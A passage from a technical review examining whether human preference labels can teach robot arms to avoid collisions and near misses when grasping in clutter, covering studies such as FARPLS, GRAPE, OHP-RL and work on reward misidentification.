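Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, studied how people make these comparisons. They asked 12 people to compare 36 pairs of recordings in which a simulated arm moved one of six cans from a table to a set of bins. Afterwards, each participant watched a recording of their own screen and explained their choices. One participant had not noticed a can knocking lightly against the table. This single example shows that people can miss contacts in this kind of video, but it doesn't give an error rate.

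Another participant saw the collisions but changed the priority he gave them after the robot knocked over a can and still picked it up. He had thought it essential that the robot not knock a can over, since it probably couldn't pick the can up afterwards. He seems to have cared about collisions mainly as a threat to the task. A reward model fitted to labels like his would learn little about harmless-looking knocks, however clearly they appeared on the screen.

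Lyu and colleagues then built an interface to help labellers. A button for each collision replays that moment, and a preview shows the collision from a suitable camera angle. Charts show whether an attempt was unusual in other ways, such as path length. The software starts with varied pairs so that labellers learn what to expect, and sometimes repeats an earlier pair. If the labeller's answer has changed, it suggests taking a break.

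In the main study, 21 people used this interface and another 21 used a plain one with two videos side by side. Everyone compared 105 pairs drawn from 30 recordings, plus 10 repeats. All the recordings showed the robot completing the task, so nobody could just choose the attempt that succeeded. On the repeated pairs, people with the aids gave the same answer 89% of the time, compared with 79% for people with the plain interface. Labelling was slower with the aids, at about 16 seconds per pair instead of 12.

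That improvement could noticeably change a reward model. If every pair were equally difficult and there were only two possible answers, a repeat rate of 79% would mean that people chose the attempt they preferred 88% of the time, and a repeat rate of 89% would mean that they chose it 94% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two attempts' scores would grow from 2.0 to 2.8, even though people's preferences had not changed.

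However, people can be consistent without being accurate, for example by missing the same light contact twice and choosing the faster attempt both times. The simulator had recorded every collision, so Lyu and colleagues could have checked people's choices against that record, but they don't report doing so. They also don't report how often labellers agreed with one another, although their software used disagreement to help decide which pairs to show. Because they tested all the aids together, it is unclear how much the collision buttons contributed.

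The study also provides little evidence about near-contact. The interface covers 11 features of an attempt, but none is the clearance between the robot and the other cans. The feature called "distance" refers to the can's distance from the table's edges and its height above the table.

Lyu and colleagues also asked the 21 people with the plain interface which features they had overlooked. None named collisions, but 14 named contact force, which is difficult to judge from a video. People evidently know to look for collisions, even if they miss some. One participant asked for a measure of severity because some collisions do no harm and others could cause serious damage.

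### When people don't know what they missed

One remedy is to let people answer "can't tell". If the 40% who miss the gap all gave that answer and the software dropped their labels, the share choosing A would return to 90% (54 of every 60 remaining labellers) and the fitted gap would return to 2.20. FDPP drops ties, which is right when the labeller couldn't see but wrong when the two attempts are equally good. An interface should therefore have separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't tell".

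The remedy works only if people know when they have missed something, and the *FARPLS* results are discouraging on that point. The two groups reported similar confidence in their labels, at 4.8 out of 7 with the plain interface and 5.3 with the aids, a difference that could easily be chance. They also gave almost identical answers, near the middle of the scale, when asked whether they might be overlooking important details. Lyu and colleagues suspect that labellers were overconfident. A person who missed a brush against the glass will probably choose the attempt that looked smoother instead of pressing "can't tell".

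Active learning could make people's judgments less reliable. It looks for pairs of attempts for which a person's answer is hard to predict, and so may select attempts that differ by only a few millimetres, which people find hardest to tell apart.

### Asking about carefulness by name

Better videos don't help when people see the gap but choose for other reasons. Suppose B reaches the mug in half the time A takes. Some labellers will dislike the 5 mm gap and still choose B because it was quicker. If all of them see the gap but only 60% choose A, a reward model with no term for speed will set w_c to ln(0.6 / 0.4) / 0.75 ≈ 0.54, less than a fifth of its original value.

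*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by asking a separate question about each aspect of an attempt, such as speed or carefulness. People watch two complete recordings and say which was better on that aspect, or that the two were equal. The researchers chose the aspects for some tasks and let the labellers name their own for others. This extends the idea behind PreSa, in which Gong and colleagues asked about safety separately from the task.

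The reward model takes a recording and the name of an aspect, and gives the attempt a Bradley–Terry score for that aspect. A labeller can say that attempt A was more careful and attempt B was faster, and neither answer affects the other. The reward model starts from a vision-language model, which should help it treat "fast" and "speed" as nearly the same thing. Torne and colleagues train the robot on recordings labelled with the separate scores rather than their sum, and later prompt it for behaviour that would score highly on the chosen aspects.

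One task was to move a slice of toast from a tray to a plate. In one attempt the robot might pick up the toast with its fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, and in another it might use the spatula but drop the toast. It is hard to say which attempt was better overall, but easy to say which was cleaner and which damaged the toast less. For this task, people compared 295 pairs of attempts and gave more than 1,477 answers, using 41 names for the aspects they judged.

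Each answer took a little over half as long as an overall preference, because people watched the videos once and then answered several questions. Labelling a pair with five answers would still take about 2.7 times as long as giving one overall preference. The extra time seems worthwhile if the alternative is a single answer that mixes clearance with speed.

Torne and colleagues compared the method with a robot trained on overall preferences and with several trained on successes and failures or on demonstrations. On four tasks with a real robot arm, using 20 trials per method, its average success rate was 38 percentage points higher than that of the next best method. That is a large improvement, but it is less clear from the simulations where it came from. In one simulation, the robot had to put two objects into the right containers in the right order. It succeeded 84% of the time with separate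 questions and 79% of the time with an equal number of overall preferences. The standard errors were 9 and 6 points, so the two approaches may work equally well on that task.

More importantly for the glass, the paper reports success rates, not collision rates. In the table-setting task, the versions trained only on successes often dropped the plates. But the example instruction for Torne and colleagues' own robot asks for good placement and a formal layout, not carefulness, so the higher success rate is weak evidence that labels about carefulness made the robot more careful. The paper also doesn't report how many labellers there were or how often they agreed.

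Asking separate questions doesn't help if the labeller didn't see the gap, and the gap may not be visible in the reward model's input either. Torne and colleagues' model receives images of 128 by 128 pixels. If such an image covers one metre of shelf, each pixel covers about 8 mm, so the 3 mm gap in the close pass is less than half a pixel wide. Their robot also has a wrist camera, which might show the gap more clearly if the gripper didn't block it. If neither camera shows the gap, even a correct label would describe something that isn't visible in the images.

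### When people see the same thing and disagree

Now suppose everyone sees B's 5 mm gap clearly. Half the labellers own expensive glasses, and 99% of them prefer A. The other half don't care and split evenly. Overall, 74.5% prefer A, almost the same as when 40% of people missed the gap. A better video would help people who missed the gap, but it wouldn't change the result here, where the robot needs to know whose glass it is.

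A researcher can test whether labellers disagree because they misjudge distance or because they have different preferences by asking a factual question alongside the preference question, such as "How close did the robot come to the glass?", and checking the answers against measured clearances. If the answers are wrong, the labellers need a better view. If they are right and people still disagree, averaging their preferences produces a penalty that is too small for some owners and too large for others.

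It may also help to have labellers use a slider to show how much better one attempt was. The software can treat the slider's position as a probability, so 75% in favour of A gives a score gap of 1.10, and 95% gives 2.94. Even a single, consistent labeller can then show how much worse it is to scrape a wine glass than a sponge. However, two people may mean different things by the same slider position. Labellers also can't react to a contact they didn't see, whether the answer comes from a click, a slider or a brain signal.

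### Contact logs and automatic judges

In simulation, nobody has to look for contacts because the software that calculates the physics can log them. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, used such logs in training a vision-language-action model. They found the strongest contact between the robot and any non-target, measured by its impulse (roughly, force multiplied by duration), and gave each attempt a quality score:

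quality = max(0, 1 − strongest impulse / T)

An attempt with no contact scores 1, and one whose strongest impulse reaches a threshold T scores 0. Deng and colleagues set T between the gentle grazes and the hard knocks that the robot made before this training. T was 10 newton-seconds for lifting a pot and 3 for two of the other tasks. They count only contacts made by the robot itself, so a held mug that hits the glass would not lower the score.

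The log detects contact very well, but this score doesn't measure clearance. The rim grasp and the close pass both score 1, because neither touched anything. A simulator can also calculate clearance if someone requests it. Like the geometric penalties, the score doesn't reflect what the robot hit. The researchers had to exempt some contacts that the tasks required, such as contact with the hammer in a hammering task. So people had already decided which contacts mattered, but in the code rather than by comparing recordings.

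A real robot has no simulator log, so Deng and colleagues also tested a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, as a judge. It received eight frames from each attempt at lifting a pot. Its instructions were to treat the pot as the target, compare where everything else was in the first and last frames, and then look for brief contacts in between. Any touch counted, however light. The researchers checked its answers on 256 attempts against the simulator's log.

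| Simulator's log | Judge answered "collision" | Judge answered "no collision" |
|---|---|---|
| Contact (108 attempts) | 60 | 48 |
| No contact (148 attempts) | 6 | 142 |

The judge was right 79% of the time, while always answering "no collision" would have been right 58% of the time. Its reports of collisions were reliable, with 60 out of 66 correct, but a quarter of the attempts it passed as clean contained a contact. One likely reason for these misses is the small number of frames, which would be more than a second apart in an eight-second attempt.

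Suppose the judge makes these errors independently on two attempts, one with a contact and one without. It ranks the pair correctly 53% of the time, ranks it backwards 2% of the time, and gives both attempts the same answer 45% of the time. If the software breaks those ties at random, the clean attempt wins 76% of comparisons, close to the 74% in the example with inattentive people. If it drops the ties, the clean attempt wins 97% of the remaining comparisons. An automatic judge can therefore shrink the penalty in the same way that people do. Dropping ties works better here because it doesn't require the judge to detect its own misses.

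When Deng and colleagues trained a robot on the judge's answers, collision quality still improved, though less than with the simulator's log. If the judge missed mostly gentle touches, its errors may also matter less than they appear to in the table. But the test doesn't show whether people would do better or worse. They would see the whole video instead of eight frames, but they would also get bored, as several of Lyu and colleagues' participants did.

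### Detecting contact and deciding what matters

These results could mean that people shouldn't label collisions at all. Fatigue doesn't affect a simulator's log, and using the log added only 0.04% to Deng and colleagues' training time, compared with 4.8% for the vision-language judge.

The other reading is that people are still needed to say which contacts matter, which neither a log nor an impulse threshold can settle.

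Both readings seem right, and they support dividing the work as in the glass-and-sponge example, where software measured the clearance and people decided how much it mattered. The collision buttons in *FARPLS* already mark contacts using the simulator's record. People may start counting the buttons instead of thinking about what each collision did, so the display should also show what the robot touched and how hard.

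How small a gap people can see still matters for real recordings without reliable measurements. Researchers could test this by simulating pairs of attempts with known clearances, from contact up to 3 cm, and asking people which attempt came closer to the glass. The results would show the clearance at which people begin to guess, and how much that changes with a second camera or a slower replay. People needed 12 seconds per pair with the plain *FARPLS* interface, and at that rate 100 pairs would take each participant about 20 minutes.

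## Whether training on preferences reduces collisions

Even if people label every near miss correctly, their labels are useful only if training on them changes how the robot moves. A direct test would fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of grasp attempts, train a robot on that model, and count collisions in the same scenes before and after training. Such a study may exist, but the closest ones described here each leave out at least one of these steps.

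A recent literature review suggests that few studies test whether training on preferences reduces collisions. For *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) screened 199 records from 2020 to 2025 and kept 20 studies, each of which had real participants and measured effects on both the robot and the people. Only four of the 20 tracked robot actions that affect safety, such as collisions, and only one asked people how safe they felt. Seven used preferences, but only one of those also tracked safety-related actions, and it studied mobile robot navigation.

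The review covers people working alongside robots, so it would probably not include a study of a robot emptying a shelf on its own. Still, it suggests that researchers who collect human feedback seldom count collisions.

### A measured fall in collisions

In *GRAPE*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues cover more of the steps from human comparisons to measured collisions than the other studies do. They train a robot on pairs of attempts and report its collision rate before and after training, both in simulation and on a real arm. However, software rather than people decides which attempt in each pair is better.

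The robot starts with OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model already fine-tuned on demonstrations, and tries each task many times. A vision-language model divides the task into stages, such as picking up a grape and moving it over a pot, and software marks the important points in each stage. GPT-4o then writes functions that calculate a cost for each stage from those points. Each attempt receives the score

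score = λ₁ × ln P(attempt) + λ₂ × exp(−total cost) + λ₃ × success

where P(attempt) is the probability that the robot's current policy would produce the attempt, "success" is 1 or 0, and the three λs are weights. The software ranks the attempts at each task and pairs each of the best m with each of the worst m, so five of each would give 25 pairs.

This score allows the trade-off that advocates of a separate constraint oppose. The cost term can't fall below zero, however bad the collision. If we ignore the first term, a push that fetches the mug scores at least λ₃, while a failed attempt without a collision scores at most λ₂. If λ₃ is larger than λ₂, the push always ranks higher. The collision cost then mainly affects the ranking within successful attempts and within failed ones.

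As in EvolvingGrasp, an attempt's score is how much likelier it has become under the new policy. The software calculates this by adding up the logarithms of the changes in likelihood over all the steps. Suppose the new policy makes each of the 70 actions in attempt A 1% likelier and leaves attempt B unchanged. With β at 1, A's score is then 0.70 higher than B's, and the Bradley–Terry model gives A a 67% chance of being the preferred attempt. Training increases that probability for the attempts the software ranked higher. The robot then makes new attempts, and the process repeats.

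To make a safer version, Zhang and colleagues lowered the threshold at which the collision cost starts to count. They also trained one version for task completion and another for speed.

| Version | Collisions, real arm | Success, real arm | Collisions, simulation | Success, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 53.3% | 34.6% | 66.5% | 27.5% |
| Task completion | 38.6% | 58.5% | 59.5% | 42.5% |
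| Speed | 58.5% | 51.7% | 57.5% | 38.5% |
| Safety | 29.8% | 54.3% | 46.0% | 37.0% |

Zhang and colleagues report a 37.44% lower collision rate, which is the average of the relative reductions on the real arm and in simulation. The rate fell by 23.5 percentage points (44.05%) on the real arm and by 20.5 points (30.83%) in simulation. The safest version still had a collision rate of about 30% on the real arm and 46% in simulation. In the first version of the paper, posted in November 2024, the reported reduction was 44.31%, close to the real-arm figure alone.

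### How much the safety objective added

Part of the reduction came from training the robot to complete tasks, which lowered the collision rate by 14.7 points on the real arm and 7 points in simulation. This may be because collisions often cause failures, for instance when the robot knocks over the object it is trying to pick up, so a preference for success also discourages some collisions.

The fairest comparison is between the safety version and the task-completion version, because both had preference training and differed in what the preferences rewarded. The safety version's collision rate was 8.8 points lower on the real arm and 13.5 points lower in simulation, a relative reduction of 23% in both cases. That figure estimates the effect of the stricter collision cost better than 37% does. It may still understate the effect of collision costs in general, because the task-completion version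 probably had one too, with a more lenient threshold.

These differences could partly be chance. With 100 attempts per version, a gap of 8.8 points on the real arm would not be unusual even if the two versions were equally safe. The 13.5-point gap in simulation seems less likely to be chance. The simulated rates are all multiples of half a percentage point, which would fit 200 attempts per version, and with that many attempts, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

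The safety version also succeeded less often than the task-completion version, so it is unclear which one the owner of the glass should choose. She wants the mug without a collision, and the table doesn't show how often each version achieved this. On the real arm, the safety version's collision-free success rate could be from 24.5%, if every collision happened during a success, to 54.3%, if none did. For the task-completion version, the range is 19.9% to 58.5%. RoboPRO reports collision-free success directly, and the same measure here would show which version she should choose.

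Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task in which the robot had to put a white box into a pot on the other side of an obstacle. The original model failed. The task-completion version put the box in the pot but hit the obstacle, and the safety version went round it. The example shows the intended effect, but they don't specify in the main text how hard a touch had to be to count towards the collision rates.

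GRAPE also succeeded more often on unfamiliar tasks. Zhang and colleagues report relative increases in success of 51.79% on familiar tasks and 58.20% on unfamiliar ones. In simulation, success rose by 9 percentage points with unfamiliar objects, 15 with unfamiliar sizes and shapes, and 21 with unfamiliar instructions, compared with 17.5 on familiar tasks. On the real arm, average success over familiar tasks and five kinds of unfamiliar ones rose from 32.3% to 50.3%. The collision rates don't separate familiar tasks from unfamiliar ones, so the reduction in collisions could be much smaller for a glass the robot has never seen.

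GRAPE is good evidence that training on pairs can reduce collisions when the pairs reflect a collision cost. It is weaker evidence that a robot can learn that cost from people, because people only chose the objective and adjusted the threshold. Zhang and colleagues used software to label the pairs because human labelling takes expertise and a long time. The pairs reflected a rule somebody had already specified, as with the rectangle in FDPP.

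### Human choices about safety

Unlike GRAPE, Tian's University of British Columbia thesis, *Safety-oriented human-robot collaboration in construction through alignment of human preference* (2024), used comparisons made by people. Tian built an online tool in which people compared the behaviour of construction robots, then used their choices to train RankNet, a neural network that scores each behaviour much as a Bradley–Terry reward model does. The robot used these scores to choose safer actions in three tasks: handing over a hammer, handing over an object while moving, and lifting steel reinforcing bars.

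Tian reports that the model predicted which behaviours people considered safer, and that its predictions closely matched the annotators' collective view even when individuals disagreed. In experiments, a real robot adapted its behaviour to the movements of the person working with it. These results do not include a collision count. Matching annotators' judgements of what looks safe does not necessarily reduce collisions, particularly if the annotators all missed the same small gap.

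The thesis also claims that combining several people's choices makes the result more objective, which is reasonable for random mistakes but not for ones that everybody makes. The main danger in its tasks also differs from that in grasping, because a construction worker can step back from a robot that comes too close, while a glass can't move away. An annotator can also easily imagine being that worker.

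The experiments by Torne and colleagues and by Pinsler and colleagues are closer to household grasping, but both groups report gains in success rather than collision rates.

*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* describes another method that uses real human preferences. It first adjusts the robot's vision system to represent a scene more in terms of what matters to the person. It then rewards the robot for movements whose images, represented this way, match the desired behaviour. On three manipulation tasks with real hardware, the method needed a fifth as much human preference data to fine-tune already trained policies.

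That approach might help the robot notice the gap beside the glass, but saving labels is a different achievement from avoiding collisions.

### Stepping in before a collision

People can also express a preference by taking over when a robot is about to do something wrong. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats each takeover as a comparison in which the person's action is preferred to the one the robot was about to take in the same situation.

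The person can therefore object to a collision before it happens and look at the gap from different sides. But the robot never carries out the rejected action, so nobody finds out whether it would have hit anything.

The robot learns from each takeover by reducing

loss = g × (distance to the person's action − distance to the rejected action)

Both distances are measured from the action the robot's current policy proposes. Suppose the robot was about to move its finger 2 cm to the left, towards the glass, and the person moved it 1 cm to the right instead. If the robot now proposes moving 1 cm to the left, that action is 2 cm from the person's and 1 cm from the rejected one, so the loss is g × (2 − 1). If it proposes what the person did, the loss is lower, at g × (0 − 3).

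The number g lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much the takeover matters. Training raises g where the person's action still looks better than the robot's own, and lowers it towards zero in ordinary situations where nobody stepped in. The robot also receives a reward for completing the task.

Mo and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm. During training, a person could take over with a 3D mouse, and the number of takeovers fell as training went on. After training, the robot worked without help and succeeded in 100% of attempts to press a bell, 70% of attempts to push a ball and 68% of attempts to move a sandbag. The best of the five other methods achieved 100%, 46% and 66% on the same tasks.

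The bell task shows that the feedback can affect how a robot makes contact. The robot has to press from above, because touching the bell from the side can tip it over. In Mo and colleagues' example, a robot trained without the preference signal slid sideways near the bell, while the one trained with it came down from above. But the bell was the target, and Mo and colleagues measured success and time, not collisions with other objects. Fewer takeovers don't necessarily mean fewer collisions either, since the person may have become more tolerant or less attentive.

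Another of their experiments suggests that warnings alone may not be enough. Pulling the robot's hand away from a glass doesn't show it how to reach the mug. In the main sandbag test, the person moved the robot close to the path it should have taken. In a variant, the person only moved it away from unsafe areas, and success fell from 68% to 52%. The success rate of a rival method that imitates takeovers more directly fell from 66% to 30%.

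Some evidence suggests that people give more useful feedback when they choose when to give it. In a virtual-reality experiment with 44 participants, Coroiu and colleagues asked whether a robot kept enough distance from the people and robots around it. Some participants could answer whenever they liked, while others had to answer after every third crate the robot delivered to a conveyor belt. Those who had to answer gave more answers, and 93% of them were positive, compared with 78% among those who chose when to answer. The answers from participants who chose when to respond better reflected how safe they said they felt afterwards.

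The difference between the groups in physical danger, measured by how soon the robot would have reached the person, was too uncertain to be clear evidence. The question's wording may also have encouraged positive answers, because the robot always stopped before a collision. Still, a system that waits for people to step in may learn more about near misses than one that asks them to comment on a fixed schedule.

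### Brain signals and named detours

Stepping in takes effort, so some researchers have tried to use people's involuntary reactions. When a person sees a robot make a mistake, the brain often produces an error-related potential, a characteristic electrical response that scalp electrodes can detect. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used these responses to train a simulated arm to carry a red can past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread.

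At each point, a classifier estimated the probability that the brain signal showed a reaction to an error. The robot received a reward of 1 minus that probability, combined with its other rewards. For most people, the classifier was right 70% to 90% of the time.

However, the 12 people's signals came from an earlier public dataset, recorded while they watched a different robot behave unexpectedly. Kim and colleagues replayed the recordings during training. Presumably a program used the arm's movement to determine when to replay an error signal, so the people's brain responses didn't set how close to the cereal box was too close.

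Kim and colleagues compared three kinds of reward. With a basic reward for success and a penalty for collisions, the robot's success rate was 0% late in training. Adding the brain signals raised it to 39%, and adding a hand-written reward for staying near a good path raised it to 54%. The robot trained with brain signals also stayed somewhat closer to that path than the one trained with only the basic reward.

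The basic reward already penalised collisions, so any tendency to avoid the obstacles could have come from that penalty. Kim and colleagues don't report a collision rate. The rise from 0% to 39% suggests that frequent, noisy feedback can help a robot learn a task it would otherwise fail, but it doesn't establish that the feedback taught the robot to avoid household objects, which was the aim.

*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) reports a result for clearance, but clearance there means how far the arm's path bends sideways. Scripts generated demonstrations in two styles, a direct path and a detour of 20 to 25 cm. Each demonstration in the first set of tasks had a label naming its style. A model learned to recognise the styles and then labelled demonstrations of a new task, and the robot trained further on these. The study did not compare pairs of attempts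 or rank one style above the other.

On the simulated clearance test, the robot followed the requested style in 75% of attempts, compared with 57% for a second robot trained on the new task without style labels. Their success rates were 82% and 85%, respectively. A robot that ignored the request and always moved the same way would follow the requested style 50% of the time, since half the requests were for each style. The improvement is therefore larger than it looks. If both robots obeyed some requests and guessed on the rest, these results would mean that the first obeyed half of the requests and the second obeyed 14%.

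On a real arm, the system learned near and far paths while carrying objects around an obstacle, then applied them to pushing a bowl. It followed all 20 requests, compared with 11 of 20 for the robot without labels. This is encouraging evidence that a robot can use what it learned about paths in one task to perform another. But the researchers counted detours instead of collisions, and a detour isn't always safe. In simulation, a path counted as wide if it bent more than about 15 cm to the side. On the mug's shelf, where the wall is 4 cm away, such a path could send the hand into the wall.

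### More training, slower motion or fewer attempts

These results show that preferences can change both how often a robot succeeds and how it moves. Only GRAPE shows fewer collisions, and its preferences came from software. People's choices would plausibly have the same effect if they reflected collisions as clearly as GRAPE's cost functions do, but none of these experiments tested that. GRAPE's result could also have explanations other than a learned preference for avoiding objects.

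One explanation is that any additional training makes a robot more competent, and a more competent robot hits fewer things. This probably explains some of the 37%, since the task-completion version also improved. It doesn't explain the remaining 23% unless the safety version had more training or better examples. The version trained for speed also collided more often than the original model on the real arm, so extra training doesn't always help.

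Shuffling the labels would be a good way to test this explanation, because the robot would get the same amount of training but the preferences would carry no information. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer* includes such a test for two other styles, where to place an object and how high to grasp it. The robot followed requests in 50% and 55% of attempts with shuffled labels, compared with 83% and 90% with unshuffled labels, so the meaning of the labels clearly mattered for those styles. A similar test for collisions would swap the preferred and rejected attempts in half the pairs.

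Slower motion might also explain the reduction in collisions. A slower robot has more time to correct its path, and an engineer could get the same benefit by setting a speed limit. GRAPE's safety version took about 11% more steps than the task-completion version on the real arm and 6% more in simulation. But the original model collided far more often than the safety version despite taking almost as many steps (142 compared with 146 on the real arm, and 73 compared with 74 in simulation). Slowness alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the reduction, though step counts don't distinguish a slow hand from one that takes a longer route. Running the task-completion version at a lower speed would show whether slower motion is enough to reduce collisions.

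A robot can also avoid collisions by attempting less. In *MOSAIC*, by contrast, a more capable robot collided more because it handled more objects. GRAPE's safety version wasn't simply holding still, since it succeeded more often than the original model, but it had fewer successes than the task-completion version, by 7% on the real arm and 13% in simulation. If it had reached for objects 7% and 13% less often, with the same risk per reach, collisions would have fallen by those percentages rather than by 23%. Fewer attempts could therefore explain up to about half of the difference in collisions, assuming successes are a fair guide to how often the robot tried.

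A direct study with human labels would need to control for all three explanations. It would also need about 460 attempts with each version of the robot to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 38.6% and 29.8% at the usual 5% significance level. At one minute per attempt, testing each version would take nearly eight hours, plus the time needed to put the glasses back.

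## Whether the effect lasts in clutter and with new objects

People can compare grasp attempts in only a limited number of scenes, and a household robot will soon face different ones, so a learned penalty is much less useful if it works only in the labelled scenes. GRAPE succeeded more often on unfamiliar tasks, but its reported collision rates combine those tasks with familiar ones.

### Four kinds of change

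A new scene can differ from the training scenes in at least four ways, and a learned penalty can fail differently under each:

- New objects: a penalty learned from wine glasses may be too mild for a thin vase and too strict for a steel tumbler of the same shape.
- Denser scenes: if the target only ever had one neighbour, moving away from that neighbour was always safe. On the mug's shelf, moving away from the glass brings the hand closer to the wall.
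- New furniture: the space above a mug is free on an open table, but a shelf may have another board there.
- A new robot: if a new gripper's fingers are 5 mm thicker on the outside, the movement that used to clear the glass by 3 mm now hits it.

A geometric penalty adapts more easily to clutter, furniture and grippers, but it can't tell a vase from a tumbler.

### When approaching from above stands in for clearance

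A penalty can match people's answers without measuring what they care about. Suppose people compare grasps on an open table, where every grasp from above clears the neighbouring objects by 25 mm and every grasp from the side passes one at 5 mm. As in the worked example, 90% of people prefer the wider berth. The designer doesn't know whether they object to the small gap or to the sideways approach, so the penalty includes both:

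penalty = a × (1 if from the side, otherwise 0) + w_c × max(0, 1 − clearance / 20 mm)

The comparisons determine only the sum a + 0.75 w_c, which must equal ln 9 ≈ 2.20. Both a = 0 with w_c = 2.93 and a = 2.20 with w_c = 0 fit perfectly. In the second case, the robot has learned a stand-in for clearance.

If the mug is instead on a shelf with plenty of room at the sides and a board just above it, a grasp from the side clears everything by 25 mm, but a grasp from above hits the board.

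| Fitted penalty | Side grasp, 25 mm clear | Grasp from above, hits the board |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance only (a = 0, w_c = 2.93) | 0 | 2.93 |
| Half of each (a = 1.10, w_c = 1.46) | 1.10 | 1.46 |
| Approach only (a = 2.20, w_c = 0) | 2.20 | 0 |

All three penalties predict people's choices on the table equally well, but the last one sends the hand into the board. More comparisons of the same kind would not help distinguish the penalties. A more useful comparison would be between a grasp from the side and a grasp from above, both with 25 mm of clearance. People should split evenly if they care only about clearance, but 90% should choose the grasp from above if they dislike sideways approaches.

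Slow motion could be another stand-in for avoiding collisions. If the careful attempts in the recordings also happened to be slow, the robot might learn to push the glass slowly instead of avoiding it. A stand-in learned by a neural network is harder to notice than one written by engineers, such as the rule of thumb that favours near-vertical grasps in clutter, which they can read and switch off for shelves.

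*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem reward confusion and relates it to a well-known failure in the video game CoinRun. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so agents trained to collect it could learn to run right instead.

### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of the problem. The researchers used three simulated tasks with known reward functions. For each task, a program used the true reward function to label 52,326 pairs of recordings. The researchers fitted a reward model to these labels, checked its predictions on new pairs, then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

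| Task | New pairs predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recordings showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of a short distance to the mouth. Moving in that direction brings the spoon closer to the mouth only until it reaches the face, but the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved behind the person's head. This bad behaviour earned a higher learned reward than good feeding did, so the fault was in the learned reward, not in the robot's training.

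This is the same mistake as approaching from above. It also means that high accuracy on held-out pairs is weak evidence that a reward model is safe to train on, because those pairs usually come from the same kinds of scene as the training pairs. The same caution applies to Tian's finding that a model closely matched annotators' judgements of construction robots.

In the reaching task, Tien and colleagues found that the learned reward improved when they removed joint angles and speeds from its input, since these had no bearing on the true reward. But removing too much is harmful. When the reward model in the feeding task had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A robot trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information was needed to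 learn the reward but not to do the task. A reward model with no information about the glass would similarly lack something it needs to learn the reward.

For scratching, neither more data nor a larger network was enough. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had made a proper scratching movement. The network already received the information needed to work this out, but had not learned to combine it. This is a good reason to give a reward model the computed clearance instead of relying on it to learn to measure gaps from images.

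These were small networks trained from scratch on labels generated by a program, and none of the tasks involved avoiding objects. A large pretrained reward model might learn fewer stand-ins. Testing this would require training a robot with the reward model, because the accuracy figures would look good either way.

### How optimisation finds the errors

A penalty that is right about almost every grasp can still lead to many collisions, because the robot picks the grasp with the best score. Suppose 1% of candidates would hit the board but get a perfect score by mistake, beating every correctly scored candidate. A robot that chose at random would hit the board 1% of the time. A robot that picks the best score would hit it 10% of the time when comparing 10 candidates, and 63% of the time when comparing 100.

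Generating more candidates helps when the penalty is correct, but it also makes the robot more likely to choose one whose penalty is wrongly low. This is known as over-optimisation. A geometric check has the same weakness wherever the map is wrong, since it treats a glass missing from the map as free space.

Reinforcement learning searches even more widely, because the robot can try movements that aren't in the recordings. In the recordings for the reaching task, high joint speed was slightly correlated with high reward. The trained arm folded up and spun far faster than it had in the recordings, and it received a high learned reward without touching the target.

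Penalising the robot for straying from familiar behaviour may work as a remedy, but it isn't dependable. FDPP did this successfully in simulation, although the strength of the penalty needed careful tuning. When Tien and colleagues penalised straying from the reward model's training data, performance got even worse, apparently because the robot learned to exploit the penalty too.

It may be safer to use a score only to choose among grasps from a good generator. *OmniDex* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides an example, though its score is a formula and not a learned reward. Its generator proposes poses for a multi-fingered hand in clutter, and the formula scores how the fingers touch the target but ignores neighbouring objects. Choosing the best of 64 proposals, instead of taking one at random, raised the share that held the object from 36.1% to 44.4% and the share free of collisions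 from 79.7% to 83.7%. Adjusting grasps directly over 200 steps to improve closely related measures of contact gave a success rate of 36.2%, and only 2.6% of grasps were free of collisions.

Fang and colleagues blame unstable optimisation and surfaces hidden from the camera. It probably also mattered that the formula left out neighbouring objects, so nothing discouraged the hand from moving into them. When the robot only chose among proposals, it was limited to grasps like the collision-free ones in the generator's training data.

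Another remedy is to label the grasps that the generator produces. Murali and colleagues did this for the network that ranks GraspGen's candidates. The original training data contained bad grasps, but none in which the gripper slightly overlapped the target, a mistake the generator sometimes made. They therefore simulated about 2,000 of the generator's grasps on each of about 7,000 objects. A ranking network trained only on these grasps did best, and one trained only on the original data scored 6.5% lower on their combined measure of accuracy and coverage.

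That took about 14 million simulated labels, more than people could supply. Researchers should therefore focus human comparisons on the highest-scoring candidates, where mistakes do the most damage, and collect new comparisons after each round of training.

### What clutter does to trained robots

Studies have produced good measurements of how clutter and new objects affect collisions, but only for robots trained on demonstrations or simulated grasps. None tested a penalty learned from preferences. The measurements still show how hard these conditions are, and so what a robot trained with such a penalty would have to handle.

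In RoboPRO, Li and colleagues tested three vision-language-action models on the same 80 tasks with and without obstacles.

| Model | Success, clean | Success, cluttered | Collisions, clean | Collisions, cluttered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 70% | 61% | 12% | 32% |
| π0 | 60% | 47% | 15% | 45% |
| X-VLA | 50% | 40% | 9% | 39% |

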